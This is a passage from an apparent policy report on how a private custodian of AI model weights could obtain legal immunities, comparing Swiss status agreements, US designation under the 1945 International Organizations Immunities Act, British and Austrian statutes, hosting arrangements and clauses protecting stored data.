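The two most recent grants, to Justice Rapid Response and the International Finance Facility for Education (IFFEd), date from 18 December 2025. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Switzerland concludes two new status agreements with organisations active in International Geneva* (2025) emphasises both organisations' links with governments. A group of states, including Switzerland, created Justice Rapid Response as an association in 2011, and it has sent more than 800 experts to help investigate international crimes and serious human rights violations. IFFEd grew out of a commission led by the former British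 prime minister Gordon Brown, with heads of state and government among its members. It became a Swiss foundation only in 2023, so a long record is not essential if the political backing is strong.

The World Economic Forum, which signed its agreement on 23 January 2015, is harder to reconcile with the exclusion of non-governmental organisations. It is a foundation that gets most of its members and money from large companies, and on the dispatch's description it looks much like a non-governmental organisation. Its agreement suggests that corporate backing does not disqualify an applicant that is prominent enough internationally and valuable enough to Switzerland, though few new applicants could match the Forum in either respect.

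### Narrow and full packages

The agreements differ greatly in what they protect. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Geneva foundation that mediates in armed conflicts, signed a narrow one on 3 July 2015. Gavi has a headquarters agreement, a type that, according to the dispatch, governs a body's entire legal status in Switzerland. The table compares the Centre's agreement with the usual contents of a headquarters agreement and with the most that the Ordinance allows a quasi-governmental organisation.

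| | Quasi-governmental organisation | Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue | Headquarters agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archives and documents | Inviolable | Inviolable, including data carriers | Inviolable |
| Premises and other property | No protection | No protection | Inviolable |
| Lawsuits and enforcement | No immunity for the organisation | No immunity | Immunity from both |
| Taxes | Exempt from direct and indirect taxes | Exempt from direct and indirect taxes, but not import duties | Exempt, usually including customs duties |
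| Staff | Tax-free salaries and easier entry for foreigners; possible immunity for board members | Easier entry for foreigners | Diplomatic status for senior officials; immunity for official acts for others |

The Centre's existing agreement would be valuable to a custodian of data because police with a warrant could enter the building but could not lawfully take or read the drives. This protection also covers data carriers that the Centre holds but does not own. A mediator needs it because warring parties will not share their positions if a prosecutor can later read the notes.

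But a Swiss court could still hear a lawsuit against the Centre and issue an injunction. A mediator may be able to tolerate this risk, but it would be serious for an escrow agent, which has to release deposits on time. An applicant that needs protection from injunctions must therefore persuade the government to add immunity from legal process, and explain why inviolable archives would not be enough.

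Gavi could make a stronger case for full protection than most private bodies, because governments back it and the Global Fund's agreement is a precedent.

### How the government decides

The Federal Council makes the grant and can conclude the agreement on its own authority. If the grant will last a year or more, it must first consult the canton where the body is based and the neighbouring cantons. It must also consult the body's home canton on any exception to that canton's tax law. A senior foreign ministry official then usually signs the agreement. The 2025 agreements took six days from approval to signature, while ICoCA's took from 3 July to 18 November 2019.

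Grants normally last as long as the body works in Switzerland, but the Act allows the government to limit their duration, which it does mainly for conferences and temporary commissions. The government can delegate time-limited grants to the foreign ministry, but the ministry cannot conclude a permanent agreement on its own authority.

Parliament does not have to approve each grant because it consented in advance by passing the Act. Citizens could demand a referendum on the Act until 11 October 2007, according to the Swiss Federal Assembly's *Loi sur l'Etat hôte* (2007). The government has sometimes sought political support anyway. Before it signed the ICRC agreement, it consulted the foreign affairs committees of both chambers, which raised no objection. Parliament controls the budget for subsidies and could amend the Act.

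Courts have even less of a role. According to the dispatch, a grant to an organisation is an act of government, not an administrative decision that people can appeal. The Act also creates no right to immunity, so a rejected applicant has little to argue in court. The dispatch is the government's own account of its powers, but the Act's wording supports it, providing throughout that the government "may" grant immunities.

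One challenge did reach the Federal Supreme Court under the earlier decree. It concerned the 1976 tax agreement with IATA, which needed the consent of the canton of Geneva. In October 1978 the court reviewed that consent only for arbitrariness, and found none in the canton's treatment of IATA as a public international organisation. This route for challenges may since have narrowed, because the Act, at least in its English translation, refers to consulting cantons and no longer to their approval.

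Under this procedure, a supportive government can act quickly, without a parliamentary vote or long litigation by opponents, but if a hostile or indifferent government refuses, the applicant has no effective appeal. The body may have more recourse once an agreement is signed. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, for instance, can take a dispute about its agreement to three arbitrators, whose ruling binds the Swiss government.

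### Staff and creditors without a court

If a body has full immunity, an employee it dismisses unfairly or a supplier it fails to pay ordinarily cannot sue it in a Swiss court unless the body waives that immunity. A treaty organisation at least answers to its member states, but a private foundation may answer mainly to its own board, which has an interest in rejecting the claim.

In the dispatch, the Swiss Federal Council acknowledged continuing problems for domestic workers in the households of diplomats and international officials, partly because their employers were immune from suit. It also conceded that diplomatic pressure on those employers had limits.

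Under Article 28 of the Act, when the government concludes a headquarters agreement, it must ensure that the organisation adopts "appropriate measures" for the satisfactory settlement of private-law disputes, including contract disputes. The same duty covers disputes involving staff whose official immunity has not been waived. According to the dispatch, every earlier headquarters agreement had imposed this obligation, which the government traced to the right to a fair hearing in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

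This works reasonably well for a business that negotiates with the organisation. A data centre operator, for example, can insist on an arbitration clause before it signs a lease. Someone the organisation injures by accident has no contract in which to include such a clause. Article 28 covers that dispute too, but the victim depends on whatever procedure the organisation has set up.

Employees have contracts, but few can bargain over who will hear a future complaint. The Act does not require that forum to be independent of the employer, and it gives employees no way to challenge a bad one. The government can press the organisation and, in a case of abuse, revoke its immunities, but neither step compensates a dismissed employee. Even a claimant who wins an award might be unable to collect it, because Article 28 deals with settling disputes and leaves immunity from enforcement in place.

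The ICRC's 1993 agreement offers a better solution for staff, because it excludes employment disputes from the ICRC's immunity and lets employees take them to the Swiss courts. The ICRC has worked under this exception for more than thirty years, despite its unusually strong need for independence and confidentiality. That weakens the claim that a private body must be immune from lawsuits by its own employees to function. The exception does not cover suppliers or injured third parties, who still depend on a waiver or on the procedures that Article 28 requires.

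A narrow agreement avoids much of the problem, because an organisation without immunity from suit can still be taken to court. But if its archives are inviolable, a claimant may be unable to get the documents needed to prove the case. An applicant that wants full immunity could reduce the objection by accepting the ICRC's exception for staff and agreeing in advance to independent arbitration for everyone else. A custodian would give up little by doing this, provided that no court or arbitrator hearing such a claim could order access to the material in its care.

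## Obtaining designation in the United States

In Switzerland, a private body seeking immunity needs to persuade only the government, but in the United States it normally needs to persuade both Congress and the president, because American law has no general category for non-treaty bodies. The governing statute, the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945, covers organisations in which the United States takes part. The ICRC, the Global Fund and the nature conservation union IUCN obtained protection under it only after Congress passed a provision naming each of them.

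### The two steps

The definition in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title has not changed since December 1945. The applicant must be a "public international organization" in which the United States participates under a treaty, or under an act of Congress that authorises the participation or appropriates money for it. The president must then designate the organisation by executive order. Without that order, an organisation that fits the definition has no immunity under the International Organizations Immunities Act.

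Congress did not say what makes an international organisation "public". Just Security's *Some Questions About Trump's Executive Order Granting Privileges and Immunities* (2026) cites the Global Fund as an example of a body outside the term, which suggests that an organisation does not qualify just because governments contribute heavily to it and hold most of the votes on its board.

Participation is easier to prove, because lawyers can look for a statute that names the organisation. According to Just Security, Justice Department lawyers did this in 1983 for the police organisation Interpol, finding one statute that let the attorney general maintain US membership and another that authorised payment of the dues. The orders designating the World Trade Organization in 1997 and the fusion energy project ITER in 2007 cited statutes on US participation. The 2015 order for the International Renewable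 Energy Agency cited only the 1945 Act and the president's general authority.

President Trump stretched this practice in January 2026, when he designated the Board of Peace, an organisation his administration had promoted for peace-building in Gaza and possibly elsewhere. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Designating the Board of Peace as a Public International Organization* (2026), he stated that the United States participated in the Board within the meaning of the Act. But the order is dated 16 January, six days before he signed the Board's charter in Davos. He did not submit the charter to the Senate as a treaty, and Just Security found no statute or appropriation that mentioned the Board.

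Just Security concludes that the Board probably did not meet the legal test, and warns that opponents could sue to challenge its status. Even if the Board won, the litigation would take time and money. An escrow agent with a similarly doubtful designation would be in a worse position, because a developer that wanted to stop a release could challenge the designation and ask for an injunction while the court considered the challenge. A quick designation on a doubtful legal basis may therefore give the agent little protection when it needs it.

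Recognition by a single agency is not enough either. USAID, the US foreign aid agency, kept a list of organisations that it treated as public international organisations when it signed agreements with them. The *List of Public International Organizations* (2024) warns that an entry does not settle an organisation's status under any other statute.

### What designation gives

A designated organisation gets most of the protections a custodian would want. Its archives are inviolable. The authorities may not confiscate its property, and they may not search it unless the organisation expressly waives its immunity. These property protections apply wherever the property is and "by whomsoever held", so they should cover an organisation's own servers in a rented data centre. Its official communications are treated like those of foreign governments.

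The Act gives the organisation the same immunity from suit and judicial process "as is enjoyed by foreign governments". In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court held that this means the immunity foreign governments have today, which does not cover lawsuits over their commercial activity.

Under the statute on foreign governments' immunity, courts judge whether an activity is commercial by its nature, not its purpose. Any business might store a company's files for a fee, so a court could well treat weight escrow as commercial even if the agent were a charity with a public mandate. A depositor could then sue in an American court to prevent a release. The protection of archives and the ban on searches should still apply, because the Act's wording does not tie them to the immunity of foreign governments.

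The organisation can also waive its immunity in a contract. A cautious depositor might insist on a waiver before handing over its weights, and an agent that needed depositors would find it hard to refuse.

Only staff whom the State Department has accepted are immune for their official acts. If the secretary of state decides that a person's continued presence is undesirable, that person loses the benefits of the Act after a reasonable time to leave the country. A custodian that relied on one foreign engineer to guard its decryption key would therefore risk losing that engineer.

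The Act also contains no exemption from export controls, and its customs provisions cover only goods entering the United States. So a designated custodian could still receive an "is informed" letter. The government would have trouble searching the custodian's premises for proof of a breach, but it could punish the beneficiary or the company that carried the data.

The president can grant some immunities and withhold others. Ronald Reagan's 1983 order for Interpol withheld the inviolability of archives and the protection from search and confiscation. Interpol did not receive these protections until Barack Obama amended the order in December 2009. An escrow agent designated under a similar order would lack the protections most important to a custodian of data.

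### The special statutes

Congress has repeatedly opened the Act to organisations that do not fit its definition. Some are intergovernmental bodies that the United States cannot or does not join, such as the African Union. The ICRC, IUCN and the Global Fund are the most useful precedents for an applicant founded under private law.

| | Act of Congress | Executive order | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
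| ICRC | 22 U.S.C. 288f-3, 22 December 1987 | 12643, 23 June 1988 | Six months |
| IUCN | 22 U.S.C. 288f-4, 30 April 1994 | 12986, 18 January 1996 | Almost 21 months |
| Global Fund | 22 U.S.C. 288f-6, 23 January 2004 | 13395, 13 January 2006 | Almost two years |

All three provisions use nearly the same formula. The president may extend the Act to the named body in the same manner, to the same extent and on the same conditions as to an organisation in which the United States participates. This removes the need to show that the body meets the ordinary definition, but leaves the decision to the president, and the intervals in the table show that he may take a long time to make it.

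Only the ICRC's provision gives a reason. Congress cited the ICRC's "unique status as an impartial humanitarian body named in the Geneva Conventions", which makes the provision hard for other bodies to use as a precedent. The provisions for IUCN and the Global Fund are more encouraging to a new applicant because they show that Congress can admit a body without finding that it is unique or that a treaty assigned its work.

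IUCN, which combines states, government agencies and non-governmental organisations, received a narrower grant than the Global Fund. Executive Order 12986 appears to extend only the privileges connected with immunity from suit, although Congress had allowed the president to grant everything in the Act. Executive Order 12643 seems to give the ICRC the Act's benefits without a similar restriction.

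Congress put the ICRC and IUCN provisions into general laws on foreign relations and the Global Fund's into a large spending law, so none of the three needed its own bill. An applicant therefore needs a legislator who can add a short clause to a bill that Congress already intends to pass. This is much easier than persuading both chambers to debate the immunity of a little-known foundation, but negotiators can also drop the clause with little notice.

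### Gavi, CEPI and the bills still waiting

Neither Gavi nor CEPI, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, seems to have obtained designation. A June 2026 copy of the U.S. Code's list of designated bodies includes neither. That copy was not fully up to date, since it also omits the Board of Peace, but older editions do not list Gavi or CEPI either.

CEPI came close to obtaining designation. Several countries and private partners launched it in 2017 to finance epidemic vaccines that lacked an adequate market. On 23 March 2020, Representatives Ami Bera and Ted Yoho introduced the *Securing America From Epidemics Act*. The bill authorised US participation in CEPI and stated that CEPI "shall be considered a public international organization" for the purposes of the 1945 Act.

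The bill the House passed on 18 November 2020 no longer contained the clause on immunities. The U.S. Congress's revised text instead let the foreign aid agency appoint an employee to CEPI's Investors Council. The authorization for US participation became law in December 2021 as part of the annual defence legislation. The provision, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Authorization for United States participation in the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations*, covers American representatives and reports to Congress but does not mention immunities.

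CEPI can now show that Congress has authorised US participation. It would still have to persuade a president that it is a public international organisation, a point the deleted clause would have settled. Its case shows that Congress may support an organisation's work and authorise the United States to join and fund it without wanting to exempt it from American courts. This happened to a vaccine coalition during a pandemic, so a custodian of AI weights should not expect official support for escrow to bring immunity automatically.

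Even established organisations of states can wait a long time. The U.S. Congress's *S. 1579* (2025) would let the president extend the Act to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the physics laboratory CERN and the Pacific Islands Forum. Senator James Risch, who chairs the Foreign Relations Committee, introduced the bill on 1 May 2025, and his committee approved it without amendment. PolicySoup's *PARTNER with ASEAN, CERN, and PIF Act* still listed it on the Senate calendar in September 2026. A House bill described in PolicySoup's *PARTNER Act* adds the Caribbean Community and the African Union. That bill had reached the Senate and gone to the same committee.

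A private escrow agent would be asking for more than CERN, with less institutional support. CERN has a treaty and European governments as members, and senators don't need to be persuaded that a physics laboratory is a public institution.

### Why ICANN stayed under American law

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) never received immunity, although it had a stronger claim to a worldwide function than most applicants. ICANN coordinates the internet's naming system, which includes deciding who runs endings such as .org or .africa. It has been a California non-profit corporation since 1998, and it performed its central technical functions under a contract with the US Commerce Department until October 2016.

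Other governments had long objected to this American role. In 2006 a strategy committee set up by ICANN's chief executive considered whether ICANN should have a more international legal status. In its March 2007 report, the committee advised ICANN's board to explore with the US government, other governments and the internet community whether ICANN should become a private international organisation based in the United States. ICANN would have kept its private governance and gained some immunity.

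In a 2009 agreement with the US Commerce Department, ICANN promised to remain a non-profit corporation headquartered in the United States. When the department announced in 2014 that it would give up its supervisory role, it ruled out handing that role to governments or an intergovernmental organisation. Its contract with ICANN ended in 2016, but ICANN remained subject to American courts and sanctions like any other Californian corporation.

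A working group on ICANN's accountability then considered jurisdiction. Supporters of immunity, including the Brazilian government and some civil society groups from developing countries, argued that one country's courts should not have power over a resource that every country uses. They also worried about US sanctions, because ICANN needs a licence from the Treasury to do certain business with people in sanctioned countries.

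Recent lawsuits gave the argument some support. Victims of terrorism who had won judgments against Iran tried to seize the country's .ir domain by serving legal papers on ICANN. A federal appeals court rejected the attempt in August 2016, largely because a seizure could harm third parties who depended on the domain. ICANN won without immunity, but it had to rely on the judges' discretion. An escrow agent could face similar claims from creditors of a depositor or a beneficiary.

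The dispute over the .africa domain resembles a blocked escrow release even more closely. In April 2016, after a rival applicant sued, a federal judge in Los Angeles temporarily barred ICANN from assigning the domain to the applicant that the African Union supported. ICANN could not assign it until February 2017, after a state court refused to keep the block in place. The delay of about ten months was a nuisance for an internet domain, but a similar delay would do far more harm to the beneficiary of a weight escrow.

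Opponents of immunity replied that the courts helped hold ICANN accountable. Under reforms adopted in 2016, bodies representing internet users, companies and governments could remove its directors and go to court if the board ignored their rights. These powers rested on Californian non-profit law. A domain company that ICANN treated unfairly could also sue it for breach of contract, subject to the limits in its agreement. Immunity might have shielded ICANN's board from its own community as well as from foreign and American governments.

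Supporters answered with a proposal for partial immunity. ICANN would remain a California corporation, and courts would continue to enforce its internal rules, but its global policy and technical decisions would be immune. They cited the International Fertilizer Development Center, a non-profit in Alabama that the president designated in 1977, as evidence that a body incorporated in the United States could obtain immunity. The proposal met the objection about accountability better than full immunity did, but it was hard to separate internal governance from global decisions. A complaint that the board broke its own rules when it assigned a domain, for example, concerns both.

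The group could not agree to recommend immunity or a move abroad. Its final report, completed in 2018, proposed that ICANN seek sanctions licences for its applicants and offer more choice of governing law in some of its contracts. Brazil dissented because the report left ICANN under American jurisdiction.

ICANN therefore had no united request to take to Congress, and the US government had shown no interest in sponsoring one. ICANN's existing arrangements also worked well enough for most of the people who could have changed them. The best argument for immunity was about harm that might come later, but immunity would have removed legal remedies immediately.

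Under the proposal, the United States would have granted immunity through the 1945 Act, and a president could have revoked it. Governments that distrusted American control of ICANN would still have depended on American goodwill.

### What a private applicant needs

A private escrow agent would first need a sponsor in Congress, preferably one with influence over a foreign affairs or spending bill. The agent should ask for a provision like the Global Fund's, which names the body and authorises the president to extend the Act to it. A provision that only authorises US participation, like CEPI's, would leave room for dispute over whether a private foundation is a public international organisation.

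The escrow agent would also need a form of US participation that its other users could accept. An American official on the board and an American contribution would help persuade Congress that the agent served a public purpose. But a foreign government that wanted escrow because it feared an American cut-off might object to giving the United States a vote on releases. The United States could instead sit on a body that audits security and finances, with no say over individual deposits. Congress can waive the legal requirement of participation by special statute, as it did for the African Union, but its members may still ask what the United States gets from an organisation it does not help to run.

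US participation in a body may also end. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies, including IUCN, in a memorandum published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). The 1945 definition refers to an organisation in which the United States "participates", so a body that qualified only on that basis might face the argument that it no longer does. IUCN has a better answer to that argument because Congress provided for it by name.

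Finally, the agent would need a president willing to sign an order that protects its archives and gives it immunity from searches as well as lawsuits. A president who saw foreign access to American models as a benefit for allies might agree, but one who wanted to keep the power to cut off access would have little reason to sign, since the immunity would make that power harder to use against a copy already in the United States.

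## Other host states, hosting by an existing organisation, and protection abroad

A body founded under private law can also apply for immunity outside Switzerland and the United States, or work inside an organisation that already has it. The United Kingdom, like the United States, grants such bodies immunity through legislation that names them. Austria has a general statute, but it offers immunity mainly to bodies with public members. A host state's promise of immunity does not bind other states, so an organisation must also consider its protection in the other countries where it keeps property or sends staff.

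### A special Act in the United Kingdom

British governments normally grant immunities by Order in Council, secondary legislation that the monarch approves on ministers' advice. The International Organisations Act 1968 gives them a general power to do this. They used it for Interpol in July 2023, in *The International Criminal Police Organisation (Immunities and Privileges) Order 2023* (2023).

The ICRC and the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association (CPA), a network of parliamentarians with more than 180 branches, could not use this route. *Policy background*, part of the official notes on the later legislation, explains that the 1968 Act did not apply because neither is an intergovernmental organisation. A similar power in the International Development Act 2002 did not apply either. Parliament therefore passed the *Commonwealth Parliamentary Association and International Committee of the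 Red Cross (Status) Act* (2025), which covers only these two bodies.

The ICRC wanted to protect its confidential information from the courts, while the CPA wanted to stop being a British charity. When it welcomed the bill, the CPA explained that it had been a charity since 1971, which put an association of parliamentarians from across the Commonwealth under the UK Charity Commission. *Policy background* adds that the CPA faced restrictions on signing international statements.

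In a briefing, CPA (2024) says that the lack of recognition "creates risks to their ongoing operation in the UK". The CPA had some bargaining power because, with branches in nine regions, it could move its secretariat out of London.

Even with these arguments, legislation took two attempts. Maria Miller, a Conservative member of parliament, introduced a bill in December 2023. According to Westminster Brief, a website that tracks bills, it passed the Commons and had its second reading in the Lords on 17 May 2024, but did not progress further. According to UK Parliament's record of the Act (2025), the new Labour government then introduced its own bill, which became law on 16 January 2025.

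The Act only allows the government to grant immunity by making an Order in Council for each body, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the draft. A private custodian following this route would therefore need Parliament's approval twice, first for an Act and then for an order.

An order can grant immunity from suit and legal process, and can make archives and premises as inviolable as an embassy's. It can also lift bans and restrictions on exporting goods for the organisation's official use. This would help a weight escrow agent, because American designation does not exempt an organisation from export controls, but a file sent over a network may not count as "goods".

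The list of possible immunities does not include free communication or protection for property outside the archives and premises. An agent that rented space in a commercial data centre would therefore have to show that the weights on its servers were part of its official archives.

The government does not have to grant everything on the list. According to *Commentary on provisions of Act*, the government will give each body what its functions require. Only the CPA's Secretary-General may receive personal immunity, and the government does not intend to protect the CPA's branches. The ICRC's provision allows protection for several classes of staff. An escrow agent would need a provision closer to the ICRC's, because the person holding its decryption key would probably be an engineer rather than the chief executive.

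An order under the Act can also protect confidential information that the ICRC has given to the British government. It can exempt the information from disclosure in civil cases and under laws such as those on freedom of information, but not in criminal proceedings. The provision was necessary because making the ICRC's archives inviolable would not protect copies in a ministry's files. An escrow agent that shared its security plans with British officials would have the same problem.

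If a lawsuit raises the question of whether someone is entitled to immunity under an order, the foreign secretary can issue a certificate stating the relevant facts, which the court must accept. A certificate could shorten a dispute over an escrow agent's status, if the foreign secretary were willing to issue one.

### Public and private members in Austria

In 2021, Austria replaced two older statutes with a headquarters law, the *Bundesgesetz zur Stärkung Österreichs als internationaler Amtssitz- und Konferenzstandort*, usually called the Amtssitzgesetz. The law treats bodies with public members very differently from non-governmental organisations.

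A body can receive immunities in Austria without international legal personality, but its members must be states, international organisations or public-law institutions from several countries. The Austrian government's explanatory notes (*Erläuterungen*) give as examples the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute near Vienna, and the secretariat of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which governments coordinate export controls on weapons and on technology with military uses.

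Such a body can receive all the privileges and immunities that an intergovernmental organisation can, including inviolability of its premises, property and archives, immunity from lawsuits and enforcement, and exemption from export bans and restrictions. The law requires an exception for damages claims over motor vehicles. An escrow agent might therefore obtain full protection in Austria without a treaty if its founders were, for example, public universities and government research institutes. A developer could deposit its weights with such an agent, but would probably disqualify the agent by becoming a member.

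A body with private members could try to qualify as an international organisation instead, since the Austrian definition covers "other" organisations besides intergovernmental ones if they have international legal personality. Its eligibility could then depend on the disputed question of whether a private-law body can acquire such personality through its work and recognition by states. The ICRC could make a good case under this definition, but a newly founded escrow agent would have little work or recognition to support its claim.

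The Austrian government can grant immunities only if Austria takes part in the body or has another foreign-policy interest in it. The government must also ensure that people with claims against the body have an effective remedy, and an arbitral tribunal hears disputes that Austrian courts cannot. Before making a grant, it needs the consent of the Main Committee of the National Council, the lower house of parliament. The Swiss government needs no such consent for an individual agreement.

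Austria can make the grant by regulation or by international agreement. According to the explanatory notes, it cannot conclude an international agreement with a body that lacks international personality, but it can conclude one with states or international organisations that participate in the body. An escrow agent founded by universities might therefore have to rely on a regulation, with no treaty partner to object if Austria later changed the terms.

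The first uses of the new law did not test its limits. Schallenberg (2022), then Austria's foreign minister, told parliament that only NATO had applied for immunities under it, for a liaison office with two officers. The government later used the same provisions for the International Vaccine Institute, which the Austrian Federal Chancellery's *Erläuterungen* describe as an international organisation.

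A separate part of the law covers non-governmental organisations, and it gives them no immunity. To be recognised as an international non-governmental organisation, an applicant needs members from different countries, a close relationship with an international organisation, and a permanent Austrian office with about five full-time staff. It must also do a significant part of its work in Austria and serve Austria's foreign-policy interests.

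An organisation can become a "quasi-international organisation" if it meets further conditions. The tax office must recognise it as non-profit, it must work in at least two states, and its structure and activities must resemble or closely relate to those of an international organisation. States, international organisations or similar public bodies must also make up a majority of its members or provide at least 25% of its funding.

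Payments for services do not count towards the 25%. If a government paid an escrow agent an annual fee to keep a copy of a model available, the fee would not help the agent qualify, but an unconditional grant towards its running costs would.

Austria gives quasi-international organisations tax exemptions, freedom from currency controls and easier access to the labour market for foreign staff. A Swiss quasi-governmental organisation also gets inviolable archives. The Austrian Federal Chancellery's *Verordnung der Bundesregierung betreffend Quasi-Internationale Organisationen im Kalenderjahr 2021 (QuIOV 2021)*, a draft list under the previous law, includes the Ban Ki-moon Centre for Global Citizens in Vienna. The Austrian status would not stop police with a warrant from searching the Centre's files.

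Rejected applicants for these two weaker statuses can demand a formal decision and challenge it before the Federal Administrative Court (Schallenberg, 2021), a remedy that Switzerland does not offer. Schallenberg counted 19 recognised non-governmental organisations and nine quasi-international organisations on 30 April 2021, just before the new law took effect.

### Working inside another organisation

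A programme with no legal personality cannot sign contracts, employ staff or own a server. Under a hosting arrangement, an existing organisation does these things for it. If the host has immunity, that immunity covers the programme's files and equipment because they legally belong to the host.

Unitaid, which finances new medicines and tests for diseases including HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, works in this way. Brazil, Chile, France, Norway and the United Kingdom launched it in 2006. It has its own executive board, but WHO hosts its secretariat and employs its staff.

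The Global Fund's arrangement with WHO was less complete because the Fund was already a foundation with legal personality. Their administrative services agreement gave the staff WHO's immunities but did not protect the foundation itself.

The Global Fund soon found it restrictive to share authority over its staff with WHO. In June 2003, its board asked for changes to bring greater efficiency and "independent authority for decisions and actions". The 2004 headquarters agreement then removed the main reason for relying on WHO in Geneva.

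The Fund still kept the arrangement until the end of 2008. Leaving gave it control over its own administration, but its staff lost WHO's protection abroad.

A custodian could probably start work much sooner if it were hosted by an existing organisation than if it sought its own status, since it would need no new legislation or status agreement. Gavi and the Global Fund both began this way, and their experience suggests that a new body could use hosting as a temporary stage while it builds the record it needs to apply for its own status. But the choice of host may be limited. In Switzerland, Article 8 of the Host State Ordinance restricts the hosting of other international bodies.

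Hosting creates a particular difficulty for weight escrow because the host's chief executive, not the programme's board, would decide whether to waive immunity if a court asked for the weights. The host's member states could also press the host to delay a release or end the arrangement. If the developer's government were an influential member, the beneficiary would again depend on the government whose interference it had wanted to avoid.

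A contract could state that only the programme's board may order a release. But the host would still employ the engineers and own the servers. The programme has no legal personality and could not sue to enforce the contract, so its founders would need to sign it themselves.

### Protection in other countries

WHO's immunities extend well beyond Switzerland because many states have joined the 1947 convention on the UN's specialised agencies. A private body's headquarters agreement protects it only in the host state. After Switzerland signed its agreement with the Global Fund, courts in Senegal or Mozambique could still hear claims against the Fund and order the seizure of its property there.

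To fill these gaps, the Fund drew up a multilateral agreement on privileges and immunities that any state could join. According to Global Fund (2019), the agreement entered into force on 17 April 2019, when Senegal became the tenth country to ratify it. The other nine were Eswatini, Ethiopia, Georgia, Liberia, Malawi, Moldova, Mozambique, Rwanda and Togo. Switzerland, the United States, Uganda and Zimbabwe had granted similar protection under their own laws.

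The Fund therefore had protection in 14 countries more than ten years after it lost WHO's protection. Two of them, Switzerland and the United States, did not receive its grants. It was supporting programmes in more than 100 countries at the time, so only about one recipient in ten had granted it immunity. The ICRC has protection in far more states, over 110 according to *Policy background*, but it has had much longer to reach agreements and can cite its role in the Geneva Conventions.

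States have little incentive to ratify such an agreement quickly. Most countries received the Fund's grants without giving it immunity, and ratification takes time from ministries and often from parliament. The agreement can also reduce the state's tax revenue and leave its citizens without a remedy in court. Some governments may worry that ratifying would encourage other private organisations to ask for the same treatment.

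The Fund could have made its grants conditional on ratification, but refusing money for medicines would have harmed patients more than their governments. In its 2019 announcement, the Fund only "strongly encourages" countries to join.

An escrow agent would have more leverage over its beneficiary countries than over the developer's government. It could require a country to grant it immunity before agreeing to hold a model on that country's behalf, and the country would have a good reason to accept. The developer's government would have less reason to accept, because it might prefer that no escrow existed.

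The agent would also need far fewer agreements than the Global Fund. The most important countries are those where it keeps the weights, the decryption keys and the staff who can use them. If it divided a key among offices in three countries, it would need three grants of immunity. It could seek narrow grants for particular sites, similar to the ICRC's agreement with Luxembourg for its data operations there. Customs officers could also seize a drive that a courier is carrying to the beneficiary through a country that has granted no immunity.

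The table compares these routes with those in Switzerland and the United States.

| Route | Legal act needed | Who decides | What it can cover | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss status agreement | Agreement under the Host State Act | Federal Council | From inviolable archives alone to full immunity | Switzerland |
| US designation of a private body | Act of Congress naming the body, then an executive order | Congress, then the president | Archives, property and immunity from suit, except for commercial activity | United States |
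| British special status | Act naming the body, then an Order in Council | Parliament for the Act; government and both Houses for the order | Immunity from suit; inviolable archives and premises | United Kingdom |
| Austrian immunity for bodies with public members | Regulation or international agreement | Government, with the Main Committee's consent | Full immunity | Austria |
| Austrian quasi-international status | Regulation | Foreign minister, with the labour and interior ministers | Tax, currency and hiring privileges, but no immunity | Austria |
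| Hosting | Agreement with the host organisation | Host organisation and the programme's founders | Staff the host employs and property it holds | Wherever the host has immunity |
| Global Fund's multilateral agreement | Ratification | Each state separately | The Fund, its staff and its resources | States that have ratified |

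## Drafting an agreement that covers stored data

Whichever country an escrow agent chooses, the wording of its agreement determines whether immunity covers the weights. Governments wrote most such agreements for organisations that keep their own papers, but an escrow agent holds weights that a company made and may still own.

Three agreements with private-law bodies contain wording that a custodian could borrow. The ICRC's 1993 agreement with Switzerland and the Global Fund's 2004 agreement share much of their text. The Swiss Federal Council's *Protocole modifiant l'Accord* (2020) updated the ICRC's agreement with Switzerland for digital data. The ICRC's agreement with Luxembourg of 1 June 2022 goes furthest, because the ICRC planned to use a data centre there. The Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation de l'Accord entre le Grand-Duché de Luxembourg* (2022), the bill to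 approve that agreement, contains the full text and the government's explanation.

| | ICRC and Switzerland, 1993 and 2020 | Global Fund and Switzerland, 2004 | ICRC and Luxembourg, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files that others deposit | Inviolable within the humanitarian mandate, or where the ICRC is responsible for them | Inviolable on data media that the Fund owns or possesses | Inviolable if the ICRC uses or holds them |
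| Files on another company's servers | Inviolable if the company acts for the ICRC | Unclear | Inviolable |
| Rented data centre | No specific clause | No specific clause | No entry without consent, except in emergencies |
| Remote interference by the host | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Forbidden |
| Coded or encrypted communications | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, with a ban on interception |
| Exceptions to the body's immunity from legal process | Seven | Five | Waiver only |
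| Host's treaties on exchanging data | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Luxembourg must exclude ICRC data |

### Files that belong to someone else

Article 4 of both Swiss agreements makes the organization's archives inviolable, along with all documents and data media "belonging to it or in its possession". Data media are physical carriers such as drives and tapes. This wording suits an escrow agent that keeps a developer's weights on a drive in its own vault. Even if the developer owns both the weights and the drive, the drive is in the agent's possession, so Swiss police may not take or read it.

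The wording is weaker if the agent rents space on another company's servers, because the data centre operator then owns and possesses the drives. The agent could argue that it possesses the file through the operator. But Article 4 originally mentioned data media, not data, so a prosecutor could reply that the drive is the operator's and ask for a warrant.

Article 5 of both agreements partly fills this gap by protecting assets that the organisation owns or uses for its purposes, "wherever they may be and by whomsoever they may be held". A rented server is an asset that the agent uses, so the authorities could not requisition or expropriate it. However, the clause deals with taking property, and police who copied a drive and left it in place might not have taken anything. Copying alone would compromise the weights, so the archive clause matters more to a custodian than this one.

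Lawyers disagree about whether data can count as an organisation's property. *Inviolability in the digital era* (Raab-Gray and Marelli, 2025) sets out the two main views. August Reinisch and Gian Luca Burci limit property to things and rights of economic value that the organisation could own under local law. An escrow agent with no intellectual property in a model would struggle to meet that test. Nicholas Tsagourias and Russell Buchan would also include whatever the organisation controls. Raab-Gray and Marelli prefer this wider view because the law on who can own data is unsettled. They both work for the ICRC, which benefits from a wide reading.

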